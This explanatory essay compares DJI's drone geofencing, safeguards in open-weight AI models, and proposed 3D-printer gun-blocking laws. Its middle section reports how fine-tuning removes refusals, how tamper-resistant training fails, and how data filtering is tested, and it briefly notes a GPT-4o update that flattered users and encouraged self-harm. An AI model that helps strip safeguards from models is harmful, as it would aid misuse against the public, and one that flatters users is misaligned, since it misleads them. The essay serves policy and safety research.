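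Critics worried most about pilots who don't know the rules. According to IDGA, a defence-events organisation, DJI's former head of global policy, Brendan Schulman, called the decision "a remarkable shift in drone safety strategy" and warned of its effect on people less aware of airspace restrictions. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* added that operators of hundreds of sensitive sites might have to install anti-drone defences. DJI replied that the system had always been educational and that the change in Europe had brought "no evidence of increased risk", but gave no figures.

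### What researchers detected near airports

Two studies from 2018 come closest to measuring the old system. In both, researchers put AeroScope, a DJI receiver, on a roof in Florida and recorded the positions of passing DJI drones. The Tampa study, by Wallace and colleagues, ran for 19 days. *On the Lookout* (Werfelman, 2018) describes the Daytona Beach study, which ran for 13 days.

| Zone | Tampa (258 detections) | Daytona Beach (190 detections) |
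|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0 | 6.3% |
| Authorisation | 2 detections | 7.4% |
| Enhanced warning | 50% | over 85% in the two warning categories |
| Warning | 88% | |

The Tampa percentages add up to more than 100 because zones overlapped. Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing works only if it restricts the flight in some way, since half of the detections were in places where the pilot had seen an enhanced warning and flown anyway. If they are right, DJI's change was a serious loss, because it turned restricted zones into enhanced warning zones, which Tampa's pilots so often overrode.

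The data don't quite support that conclusion. A receiver detects only drones that are flown, so it misses anyone who reads a warning and goes home, and the warnings may have worked better than they seem to have. The zones also differed in size and appeal. Few people may have wanted to fly in Tampa's restricted zones anyway, whereas the enhanced warning zones around its airports covered places where people live and work.

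The Daytona Beach results are less favorable to the hard limits. About 12 flights took place in restricted zones, where pilots needed an unlock code from DJI, though some or all of these pilots may have had one. The researchers also found that more than a fifth of flights in the area covered by the FAA's altitude map exceeded its limits, and they suggested redrawing DJI's zones to match the map.

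This problem seems to have grown while geofencing was still in place. The share of flights above the limits around Daytona Beach was about a third in 2019 and 48% in ASSURE's 2024 data, although the researchers switched from AeroScope to Remote ID receivers between those years. DJI removed its American geofencing only after these measurements. The 58% recorded across 64 sites in 2025 is weak evidence about the removal's effect, because the share was already rising and varies greatly between places (ASSURE found 26% around Terre Haute, Indiana, in the same project).

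No published study appears to isolate the effect of the removal. ASSURE finished collecting data just before it happened and called the effect unknown, but predicted more flights into protected areas. A good study could compare the European countries that switched at different times. It would also count flights inside the former restricted zones separately, because the change made those flights easier.

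### Incident counts before and after the removal

The FAA's published reports of drones near airports count what pilots, members of the public and police believed they saw, though journalists often treat them as a count of dangerous flights. *Three Case Studies on Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Near Midair Collisions* (Wallace, Winter and colleagues, 2023) reports that the FAA has acknowledged it cannot verify whether the object was a drone or whether it was breaking a rule. The paper describes an airliner that supposedly hit a drone near Chicago in 2021 and had probably hit a foil balloon. In June 2026 a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet on the approach to Kennedy Airport, and an inspection found no damage to the aircraft.

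With that caution, reports in the first quarter rose from 327 in 2024 to 411 in 2025, according to The Debrief. The limits disappeared two weeks into the 2025 quarter, but this may not explain the rise. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives a figure of 320 for the first quarter of 2026, when the limits had still not come back. The near-doubling in the title is mostly seasonal, since there were 601 reports in the second quarter of 2026 and 617 in the same quarter of 2025.

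Public attention is a likely reason for the bump in early 2025. After a surge of suspected drone activity around a Long Island airport in late 2024, the county sheriff increased monitoring there in January 2025, according to Newsday (2026). DJI made its change that same month.

Drone sighting reports more than doubled between 2015 and 2021, from 1,210 to about 2,600 a year, while DJI's limits were in force throughout. The quarterly counts for 2025 total 1,864. Geofencing may have kept the earlier numbers lower than they would otherwise have been, but sighting reports are too crude to show whether it did.

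Seizures are better evidence because they confirm that there was a drone. American authorities had seized more than 500 drones during the 2026 football World Cup by 2 July, according to Scripps News' *Drone crackdown* (2026). However, there was no comparable tournament before the flight limits were removed, and the authorities were looking unusually hard.

Wildfire figures are at best weak evidence that DJI's removal of flight limits had an effect. The U.S. Forest Service (2026) counted 218 drone sightings over active fires in 2025, compared with 125 in an earlier seven-year period. However, 184 of the 2025 sightings came from the Eaton and Palisades fires in Los Angeles, which started before the removal and continued after it. The remaining 34 are still nearly double the earlier average of 18 a year, but that increase could be due to the removal, more fires, more drones or better detection.

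### The collision near Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, a drone collided with a firefighting aircraft that was dropping water on the Palisades Fire. Avitt's *Busy airspace* (2026) reports that the drone was violating a temporary flight restriction and left a three-by-six-inch hole in the aircraft's left wing. The aircraft landed safely. Four days later, DJI lifted its flight limits in the United States. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) identifies the drone as a DJI model and cites the collision as a reason to doubt that pilots would follow the rules.

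The collision happened before DJI removed its geofencing, so the removal cannot have caused it. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* lists wildfires among the areas that DJI used to block, and DJI said on its website in 2018 that it set up temporary zones around forest fires. By these accounts, geofencing should have kept the drone out.

The drone did enter, so the limit must have been absent, out of date, unlocked or bypassed. If DJI had never added the fire to its map, the collision reveals little about hard limits in general. If the zone existed but had not reached the drone, the system failed at its weakest point, delivering current map data. The Forest Service's account of the collision does not mention geofencing, so the case is weak evidence for either side.

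### Who controls a drone after its sale

Some owners objected to geofencing on principle. They had bought their drones and often had government permission to fly, but a private company could stop them from flying. DJI drew the zones, decided which applications to fly in them to approve, and could change both through a software update. Because these were DJI's rules, a pilot who disagreed could not appeal to a regulator.

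When DJI removed the limits, prisons, power plants and airports lost a protection that the company had never been obliged to provide and could withdraw with an app update. A legal requirement would at least have given both these sites and drone operators some say, with published boundaries, a deadline for unlocking and a public process for changing the rules. It would also have applied to DJI's smaller competitors.

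The objection seems strong against zones that only DJI could unlock, but much weaker against those where a verified owner could self-authorise a flight in a few minutes. Self-authorisation would not stop a smuggler for long, but requiring DJI to unlock the zone did not either.

### When built-in limits help

DJI's limits probably prevented some dangerous flights, though nobody can say how many. They had three advantages that regulators should not assume exist elsewhere.

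The first was DJI's dominance. The company made an estimated 72% of small drones at the time of the Florida studies, and more than 96% of those that researchers detected in 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*. The second figure leaves out drones that do not broadcast Remote ID, but on either estimate DJI's default setting reached most of the people flying, and its decision to drop the setting affected them just as quickly.

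Few users seem to have changed that default. Only two of the Tampa detections were in authorisation zones, although anyone with a verified account could have unlocked those zones. The countermeasures sold online had a limited effect, because a hobbyist who does not know that he is near an airport has no reason to buy one.

Most of the misuse was also accidental or careless. Hobbyists and estate agents' photographers were among those responsible for the 2025 incidents near the Long Island airport. According to DroneLife (2026), sophisticated attacks were not the main drone problem at the World Cup. A man charged with flying too close to a tournament event in Houston had been trying to film a church. All of these people might have given up if their drones had been unable to take off.

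Built-in limits may not stop deliberate misuse. While DJI's limits were still in force, ASSURE's receivers in Terre Haute detected a flight that started at a fast-food restaurant, crossed a federal prison and continued over the county jail. DJI listed prisons among the places where it prohibited flight. If the drone was a DJI model, either the map had a gap or the pilot had bypassed the limits.

Locally run models lack the first advantage, since they come from many competing developers and no single company's default could cover most users.

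## Safeguards built into downloadable models

The closest counterpart to DJI's geofencing in a downloadable model is a safeguard that the developer trains into the weights before release. Both are defaults that the maker chooses and that apply unless the user removes them. Most pilots seem to have left DJI's limits on, but many people want a model without its safeguards, and some of them publish altered copies for others to use, so what the developer has changed inside the model matters a great deal.

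Developers of closed models also screen requests and answers with checks that run outside the model. Someone running a model locally can leave those checks out, so only safeguards in the weights have much chance of lasting.

### Refusal, tamper resistance and missing knowledge

Developers train a language model in stages. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), the model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict text across trillions of tokens. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model uses that knowledge.

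Refusal training is part of post-training. The developer gives the model dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. The model still contains the information it declines to give, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard survive fine-tuning. Some methods train the model against simulated attacks. Others scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics so that any answer it gives about them is useless. But the model has already learned the material, and traces of that learning usually remain. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves them intact underneath.

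In data filtering, the developer removes dangerous documents before pretraining, so the model never learns what was in them. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could use alignment methods for censorship, notes that a model cannot produce information missing from its pretraining unless someone trains it in later or supplies it with the request. These two exceptions are filtering's main weaknesses.

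A refusal is like a geofence, which keeps a drone out of places it could otherwise reach. Filtering training data is more like selling a drone with motors too weak to lift a heavy load. The owner can fit stronger motors but has to get them first.

### How refusals and tamper resistance have fared

Users routinely remove refusals from open-weight models. Petropoulos and colleagues count thousands of "uncensored" versions on Hugging Face, including hundreds of OpenAI's gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI researchers removed gpt-oss's refusals. The modified model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its score on a hard science benchmark.

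Researchers hoped in 2024 that better training could fix this. One method from that period, TAR, trained a model against a simulated attacker that repeatedly tried to restore the dangerous ability. Two other teams later found that models trained with TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, wrote less fluently, and did worse at unrelated tasks, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Another method, circuit breaking, held up better in a 2025 comparison. It trains the model so that harmful material produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before, while activity for harmless material stays the same.

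Circuit breaking can fail even if nobody is attacking the model. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on ordinary encyclopedia text, not chosen for its biology content, and the protection quickly stopped working. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could lose the safeguard without noticing. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that people can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

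### Filtering biology out of the training data

The main evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a paper by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

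The filter had to use little computing power per document because the training data contained hundreds of millions of documents. The researchers first used a language model to draw up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. In the fuller version of the filter, a small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which to discard. It used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, including a lot of harmless science.

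The researchers measured the effect of filtering with questions about harmless facts that tend to go with dangerous knowledge. On the public version of this test, a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never saw the options together. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense did not fall.

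Then the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected after pretraining. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text did not restore the missing biology, so a business adapting such a model would not restore it by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection this offers. Each attack took 17 hours on two high-end processors, and someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think finding good training text would be harder. The harmless dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost its creators over $200,000, and a dangerous one would probably require scarcer expertise.

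Filtering also does little if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents used together. They point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need a model to read it for them. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a beginner who has the paper and doesn't understand it, because good models explain papers to beginners very well.

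Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. When other teams removed toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, which a filter can catch, whereas rudeness or willingness to help with a crime doesn't depend on any particular document. They also added false biology to the training data to try to make the models even more ignorant, but this didn't help and often raised the models' scores.

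These were small models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about 400 times larger, and larger models tend to learn more from each example. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models would therefore need stricter filtering.

### Disputes about how long ignorance lasts

In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether filtered models are hard to retrain. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites 2026 work in which undoing a filter took orders of magnitude more computing than undoing other safeguards. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the models' numbers happened to be arranged.

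The critique relies on the fact that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs. Similarly, 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 both make 6, but adding 1 to the first number gives 9 in one case and 12 in the other. Fine-tuning makes small changes to the weights, so two models that give identical answers can learn at very different speeds. The researchers rewrote the unfiltered model's weights in a different form and, with little effort, reproduced the filtered model's apparent resistance. If a model trained on all the dangerous material can look just as resistant, slow relearning is poor evidence that ignorance protects the filtered model.

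They make the same point mathematically using mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If W is the model's weights and D is a harmful dataset drawn independently of everything the model was trained on, then

I(W; D) = 0

so the weights reveal nothing about D. But this doesn't show how fast the model would learn D, because related science may have prepared it well. The paper constructs an artificial case in which the mutual information is zero and a single training step restores the ability.

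The critique weakens the claim about computing time more than it weakens the case for filtering as a whole. Even if a model learns quickly, an attacker still needs the missing documents or a good substitute to train it. How hard it is to assemble that text is therefore a better guide to filtering's value than the 10,000 training steps that *Deep Ignorance* emphasises.

Other researchers are trying to make the ignorance harder to reverse. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of pretraining and also interrupted the training at intervals to make the model worse at predicting such text. Their small model, with a billion parameters, then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model on medical papers as it did after filtering alone. The objection about rearranged weights may apply here too, since Glarou and Jaggi also measure resistance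 by the amount of fine-tuning required.

Another approach concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training, so the developer can delete that part before release. According to the protein study, one training run then yields a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. This would suit a company that wants to give vaccine researchers access to the complete model on its own servers and publish the safer version.

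### OpenAI's tests of a deliberately misused model

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers assumed that the model's safeguards would fail and measured what a capable attacker could do afterwards. The hypothetical attacker had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

For biology, OpenAI's Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to comply with every request, use a web browser and do well on specialist biology tasks. They compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was also worse than human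 experts at finding mistakes in experimental protocols.

The altered model's scores were closer to those of other open-weight models. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than a version of DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. The true gap was probably smaller, because OpenAI had not given its competitors' models the same harmful training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the altered versions did not reach the "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

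Releasing gpt-oss in August 2025 was reasonable because the model's ability was limited; its safeguards contributed little. That argument gets harder to make with each generation. Refusals do not survive fine-tuning, so a developer whose model could reach the "High" level after fine-tuning would need other safeguards that do.

The tests also produced a discouraging result for filtering training data. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. The researchers compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

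This does not clearly contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a set of documents leaves the other half, and a large model may learn a fact from only a few mentions. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, but that its success may depend on how developers do it. They add that model documentation often omits how much data the developer removed, so outsiders can't tell a thorough filter from a superficial one.

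### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the overlap with ordinary programming

Moonshot's October 2026 release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best available test of filtering in a model near the frontier. The company removed cyberattack-related material before the open release because it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It then published results with and without the removal, which developers rarely do.

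*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test most clearly. Moonshot gave each model recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, and counted how many it could turn into a working attack within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds the scores for the previous model and a competitor.

| Model | Tasks solved |
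|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But anyone who downloads the released model still gets a far better hacking tool than K3, because the removal eliminated only about a sixth of the new training's gain in score over K3, reducing it from 57.2 points to 47.7.

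The practical cost to an attacker may be smaller still, because a local user can try as often as his hardware allows. Suppose that every task is equally hard and that each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of success within n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A score of 81.0% in three attempts implies that p is about 43%, compared with 54% for the version without the removal. The released model would reach 89% with a fourth attempt and 94% with a fifth, which is higher than the other version's score in three. This calculation probably understates the effect of the removal, because real tasks differ in difficulty and the released model may never succeed at some of them. Still, a determined attacker could make up part of the difference by making more attempts.

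Moonshot had traced the rise in hacking skill to security-related text in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If these explained most of the improvement, removing both should have brought the score down towards K3's 33.3%. It stayed at 81%, so most of the improvement must have come from something Moonshot left in.

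K3.1 Pro's ability to exploit flaws probably came from ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it behaves in unusual conditions, write a program, and correct it until it works. Good software engineers do the same things every day. Moonshot kept its general coding tasks, and K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's closed models, on a test of coding agents.

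There are other possible explanations. The filter may have missed a lot of relevant material. Kimi's launch post also describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so the removal seems to have covered only the later training, and the model would still have whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining. Moonshot could tell these explanations apart by filtering more strictly from the start, but that would mean repeating an enormous training run.

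On any of these explanations, hacking looks much harder to filter than dangerous biology. A fact about a particular virus appears in a limited number of papers, and most users will never miss it. Hacking relies on skills that appear throughout the world's code and that programmers are paying for. A filter strict enough to make K3.1 Pro bad at hacking would probably also make it bad at programming. It would also hurt defenders, who need to understand an attack to fix the flaw. Casper and colleagues listed the overlap between offensive and defensive cybersecurity as an open problem in March 2026, and Moonshot's result suggests it is a serious one.

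### How these safeguards compare with geofencing

Refusals and geofencing both work best on people who mean no harm. Someone who asks a model which cleaning products he can mix may welcome a refusal or a warning. The UK AI Security Institute makes a similar case for the optional filters that some developers ship with their models. Users can easily disable them, but they still help prevent accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and companies can build them into products. A firm that puts an open-weight model into a homework app has good reason to keep the safeguards.

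Careless users account for much less of the worry about AI models than about drones. A careless drone pilot can bring down an aircraft, but people rarely build a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network by mistake. Those risks come mainly from people who act deliberately, and a default setting is least likely to stop them.

Workarounds are also easier to share for models than for drones. If a pilot finds a way around DJI's limits, every other pilot still has to apply it to his own drone. Once someone removes a model's refusals and uploads the result, anyone can download it without knowing how to make the change.

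The largest difference is that DJI could correct the limits on a drone after selling it, whereas a developer cannot update copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Developers of closed models can still make corrections, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way.

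A developer therefore has its best chance to correct a mistake before it releases the weights. Moonshot offered K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, British and American government testers published a preliminary assessment of K3's cyber abilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Eleven days is enough to find an obvious problem but probably not to filter the data again and retrain the model.

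One advantage of the lack of updates is that a developer that changes its mind about safety cannot weaken the safeguards in copies people already have, the way DJI did with its drones. The developer may still release its next model without safeguards.

Drone owners complained that a private company was deciding where they could fly, and filtering raises a similar complaint. Pilots could see DJI's zones on a map, but a user who gets a poor answer from a filtered model may never learn that someone removed the material on purpose. *Position* warns that the same techniques would let a government delete political or historical information, and that filtering publicly available datasets could affect other developers' models without their knowledge. The danger is smaller if the filter covers a narrow technical subject and the developer publishes what kinds of documents it removed.

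### Whether delay and added cost are enough

Supporters of these safeguards usually accept that none is permanent. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious enough. Safeguards that are hard to remove may still be very valuable, because they could stop most people who want to misuse a model and give those defending against misuse more time.

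The added difficulty is most useful against novices. Someone who could assemble a good dataset on dangerous pathogens already knows a lot of biology and needs the model least. A novice who needs the model to supply that knowledge cannot easily judge which documents to give it. OpenAI's researchers noticed that some of the biology datasets they built required more expertise than they would expect a novice to have.

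Computing costs are a weaker barrier than the supply of relevant text. Nobody has shown that the twentyfold increase in *DETER* applies to the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, but if it did, the attack would take about two weeks on two processors instead of 17 hours, which a small criminal group could afford. The attack would also need about six billion tokens of relevant biology text, or some 40 passes through the original dataset instead of two, and models tend to learn less from each repeated pass.

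But if a skilled team spends $200,000 restoring a model's knowledge of pathogens and posts the model online, others can use it for free. They would have to spend the money again only if the team kept the model private. The team that posts it may not intend any harm. Wallace and colleagues note that dangerous abilities could return as a by-product of training a model for ordinary science, and a university group might well publish such a model for other researchers.

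A safeguard is useful until somebody shares a version of the model without it or another developer releases an equally capable model without the same protection. For hacking, the second had arguably happened before K3.1 Pro's weights were public, since DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash already scored higher than the filtered model on Moonshot's test. Moonshot's restraint had some value because it kept the top open-weight score from rising to 90.5%, but an attacker who found K3.1 Pro inadequate could download V4.1-Flash instead.

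For biology, the delay could be longer if the main developers all filtered their data. There are few of them, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to the cost of training, and most customers would not notice the missing data. A voluntary arrangement would be fragile, because one developer that declined could undo much of the benefit. A government that required filtering would also have to check that it worked. It could ask each developer for scores with and without the removed data, as Moonshot published, and for a second set of scores after a determined attempt to fine-tune the model, as OpenAI made with gpt-oss.

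## Software that stops 3D printers from making gun parts

An AI developer can filter a model's training data before release, but the volunteers who design printed guns do not want to make their files less useful. Two American states have therefore turned to printer manufacturers. Laws passed in New York in May 2026 and California in September would require new printers to check every job and block gun parts. Neither requirement has taken effect, so there are no results yet, and both laws allow for the possibility that the technology will not work.

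### How a printer would recognise a gun part

A 3D printer has no information about what it is making. The user opens a digital model of an object in a program called a slicer, which divides the model into thin layers and turns them into a list of movements. The printer follows the list, moving its nozzle and pushing out plastic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, gives the example of a plain rectangular part whose instructions run to 173,490 lines.

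Print-blocking software would compare each print job with a library of gun parts before printing starts. In ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, likens the software to a phone app that identifies a flower from a photo.

The simplest version would check whether a file's hash matches that of a known gun file. This would be quick and would almost never block a harmless job, but it would miss any altered file. The current proposals therefore rely on geometry. The software would measure a part's shape, dimensions and other structural features, score its resemblance to each part in a library of gun parts, and block the job if any score passed a threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more altered gun parts but also block more harmless brackets and hinges.

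### Where the check would run

The check could run in the printer, in the slicer or on a company's servers.

| Place | Privacy | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Printer | Designs stay with the user | Many printers lack the computing power |
| Slicer | Designs can stay on the user's computer | Works only if the printer rejects jobs from other software |
| Cloud | Every design goes to a company | Library stays current, but printing depends on a connection |

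Software inside the printer would have to reconstruct the object's shape from the printer's list of movements before it could compare that shape with gun parts. EFF says the small computers in many printers can't do this. A manufacturer could install a better processor, but that would noticeably raise the price of a $200 machine.

The slicer is technically a better place for the check, because it has the original shape and runs on an ordinary computer. But there are many slicers, and a check in one is useless if the owner can switch to another. EFF expects manufacturers to solve this by having an approved slicer cryptographically sign each job and building printers that reject unsigned jobs. The owner would then depend on the manufacturer's software, and the printer might become useless if the company stopped supporting it.

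Checking designs in the cloud avoids relying on the printer's weak processor and makes the library easy to update. But users must send a company every design, including those for unreleased products. Michael Weinberg, a board member of the Open Source Hardware Association, points out in 3D Printing Industry's *3D Printer Gun Screening Laws Tested by Technical and Enforcement Doubts* that many people use their printers offline.

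3D Printing Journal's *Six levels of 3D printer security against 3D-printed guns* ranks possible checks from reading file names to constant cloud monitoring, and concludes that more effective checks are always more intrusive. This is only partly right, because a slicer on a home computer might recognise gun parts nearly as well as a server could, and would mainly limit the owner's choice of software rather than his privacy.

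### New York's law

New York enacted its law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The law will eventually ban the sale or delivery of any 3D printer without blocking technology. It defines printers to include computer-controlled machines that cut an object out of solid material, so the ban will also cover some metalworking tools.

Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* sets out the timetable. State agencies have 90 days from the law's effective date to convene a working group of experts in 3D printing, artificial intelligence, firearms regulation and other fields. The group then has a year to recommend minimum standards, and the state's criminal justice agency has nine months to turn them into rules. The ban starts one year after that. If everyone uses all the time available, this comes to

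3 + 12 + 9 + 12 = 36 months

so the ban could start around the middle of 2029. But if the working group decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to issue rules until the group changes its mind.

The law also lets the state build a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer makers and software companies. A leak of files that are already online would add little risk, but the scans might include designs that are not online.

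The attorney general will be able to sue sellers, and so will anyone harmed by an unlawful sale. New York State Senate's *Section 396-EEEE* (2026) adds a penalty of $5,000 per product for a "gun industry member", a category that may not include an ordinary printer company. Gunsmiths with state and federal licences can still buy an unblocked printer once the attorney general has confirmed both.

### How California's bill lost its deadlines

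California's AB 2047 was originally stricter than New York's measure. Everytown for Gun Safety sponsored it, and early versions gave the state fixed dates for setting standards and banning the sale of printers that didn't meet them. Legislators postponed the dates, then removed them in the summer of 2026. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the bill's successive versions.

| | Before June 2026 | June 2026 | Final law |
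|---|---|---|---|
| State guidance on standards | 1 January 2028 | 1 September 2028 | Within 24 months of finding a suitable ASTM standard |
| Manufacturers confirm compliance | 1 July 2028 | 1 March 2029 | Only if the state asks for it |
| Sales ban | 1 March 2029 | 1 December 2029 | One year after the guidance |
| Crime of disabling the software to make guns | Yes | Yes | No |

ASTM International publishes technical standards for industry. The June version of California's bill allowed the state's Department of Justice to use an ASTM standard if it found one useful. The final law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 26 September, has no effect until ASTM publishes a standard. Morales (2026), in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, noted that ASTM had not yet written one.

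From 1 July 2027 at the latest, the department must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a print-blocking standard, and decide whether any such standard shows that blocking is feasible. If one does, the department has up to two years to issue guidance, and a year after that it becomes illegal to sell a printer that doesn't comply. A standard found in July 2027 could lead to a ban in mid-2030.

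If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department no longer has to look. The law would remain, and its wording does not forbid the department from continuing to look. But the ban cannot start without the department's guidance, so it might never start.

Making the ban conditional was reasonable, because with a fixed date California could have banned the sale of nearly every 3D printer before anyone had shown that a compliant one was possible. But without a deadline, manufacturers have a reason to wait instead of developing the technology. Companies can also help write ASTM standards, so the firms that would have to comply may be able to influence whether the rule ever applies to them.

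The law's requirements are also vaguer than those in the June version. According to California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026), that version required the state to set acceptable rates for missed gun parts and false alarms, and included penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The final text drops both the requirement and the penalties, but keeps an exemption for printers that the entertainment industry uses only to make props.

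People who already own a printer can keep using it. It is less clear whether they will be able to sell it. The final text leaves out an earlier exemption for private resale, but the department can add exceptions.

### Arguments for and against blocking

Supporters want to stop people from making guns rather than punish them afterwards. Everytown told the Judiciary Committee that the technology already exists and that the law would only make manufacturers use it. An employee of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, told the Associated Press that "geometric search is mature". But Physna could profit from a mandate, and finding similar shapes in an engineering catalogue is easier than detecting gun parts that people have tried to disguise.

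Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, said New York's law could be "a complete game changer", according to ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026). Other supporters claim only that imperfect blocking could still deter opportunists and serve as one safeguard among several.

Much of the campaign for AB 2047 was about teenagers. Moms Demand Action's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) cites an 18-year-old in San Jose who had 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers in his bedroom. Someone who has made that many guns probably has the skill and patience to get round a filter. A filter would be more likely to stop a curious 16-year-old who downloads a well-known file and gives up when the printer won't print it. Nobody has measured how many people are like that.

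Opponents expect evasion to be easy. The California Rifle & Pistol Association says skilled users will alter files or replace the software, and criminals will buy printers in other states. EFF adds that most people won't need those skills, because once an expert has published a version that passes the check, anyone who can print a gun today can print that one. Uncensored AI models spread the same way. Bill Decker, chairman of the Association of 3D Printing, said his association supports both states' legislation but that "it's not going to work".

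Opponents also raise objections that would apply even if blocking worked. EFF fears companies and governments would extend the scanning to copyrighted shapes or political symbols. Weinberg accepts gun control as legitimate but thinks laws should regulate guns and harmful conduct rather than a general-purpose tool. The Judiciary Committee's analysis found little conflict with the constitutional right to bear arms, since the bill regulated the sale of machines. The analysis left open whether requiring manufacturers to install the software might violate their freedom of speech.

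Legislators responded to the objection about evasion by lowering the standard. An early version of AB 2047 required software that would "effectively prevent" a technically skilled user from evading it. By June, the software only had to "substantially reduce the likelihood of foreseeable circumvention attempts". EFF's *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) treats this change as an admission that the technology doesn't work. The change seems more like an admission that the technology won't stop experts, which leaves open whether stopping some beginners is worth the burden on everyone else.

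### Why most blocked jobs could be innocent

The burden on people printing other things depends largely on how rare gun parts are among all print jobs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a state's printers handle one million jobs, 100 of them gun parts, and that the software detects 95% of the gun parts and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else.

| | Blocked | Printed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
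| Gun parts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The software is right about 99% of the time, yet fewer than 1% of the jobs it blocks are gun parts:

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

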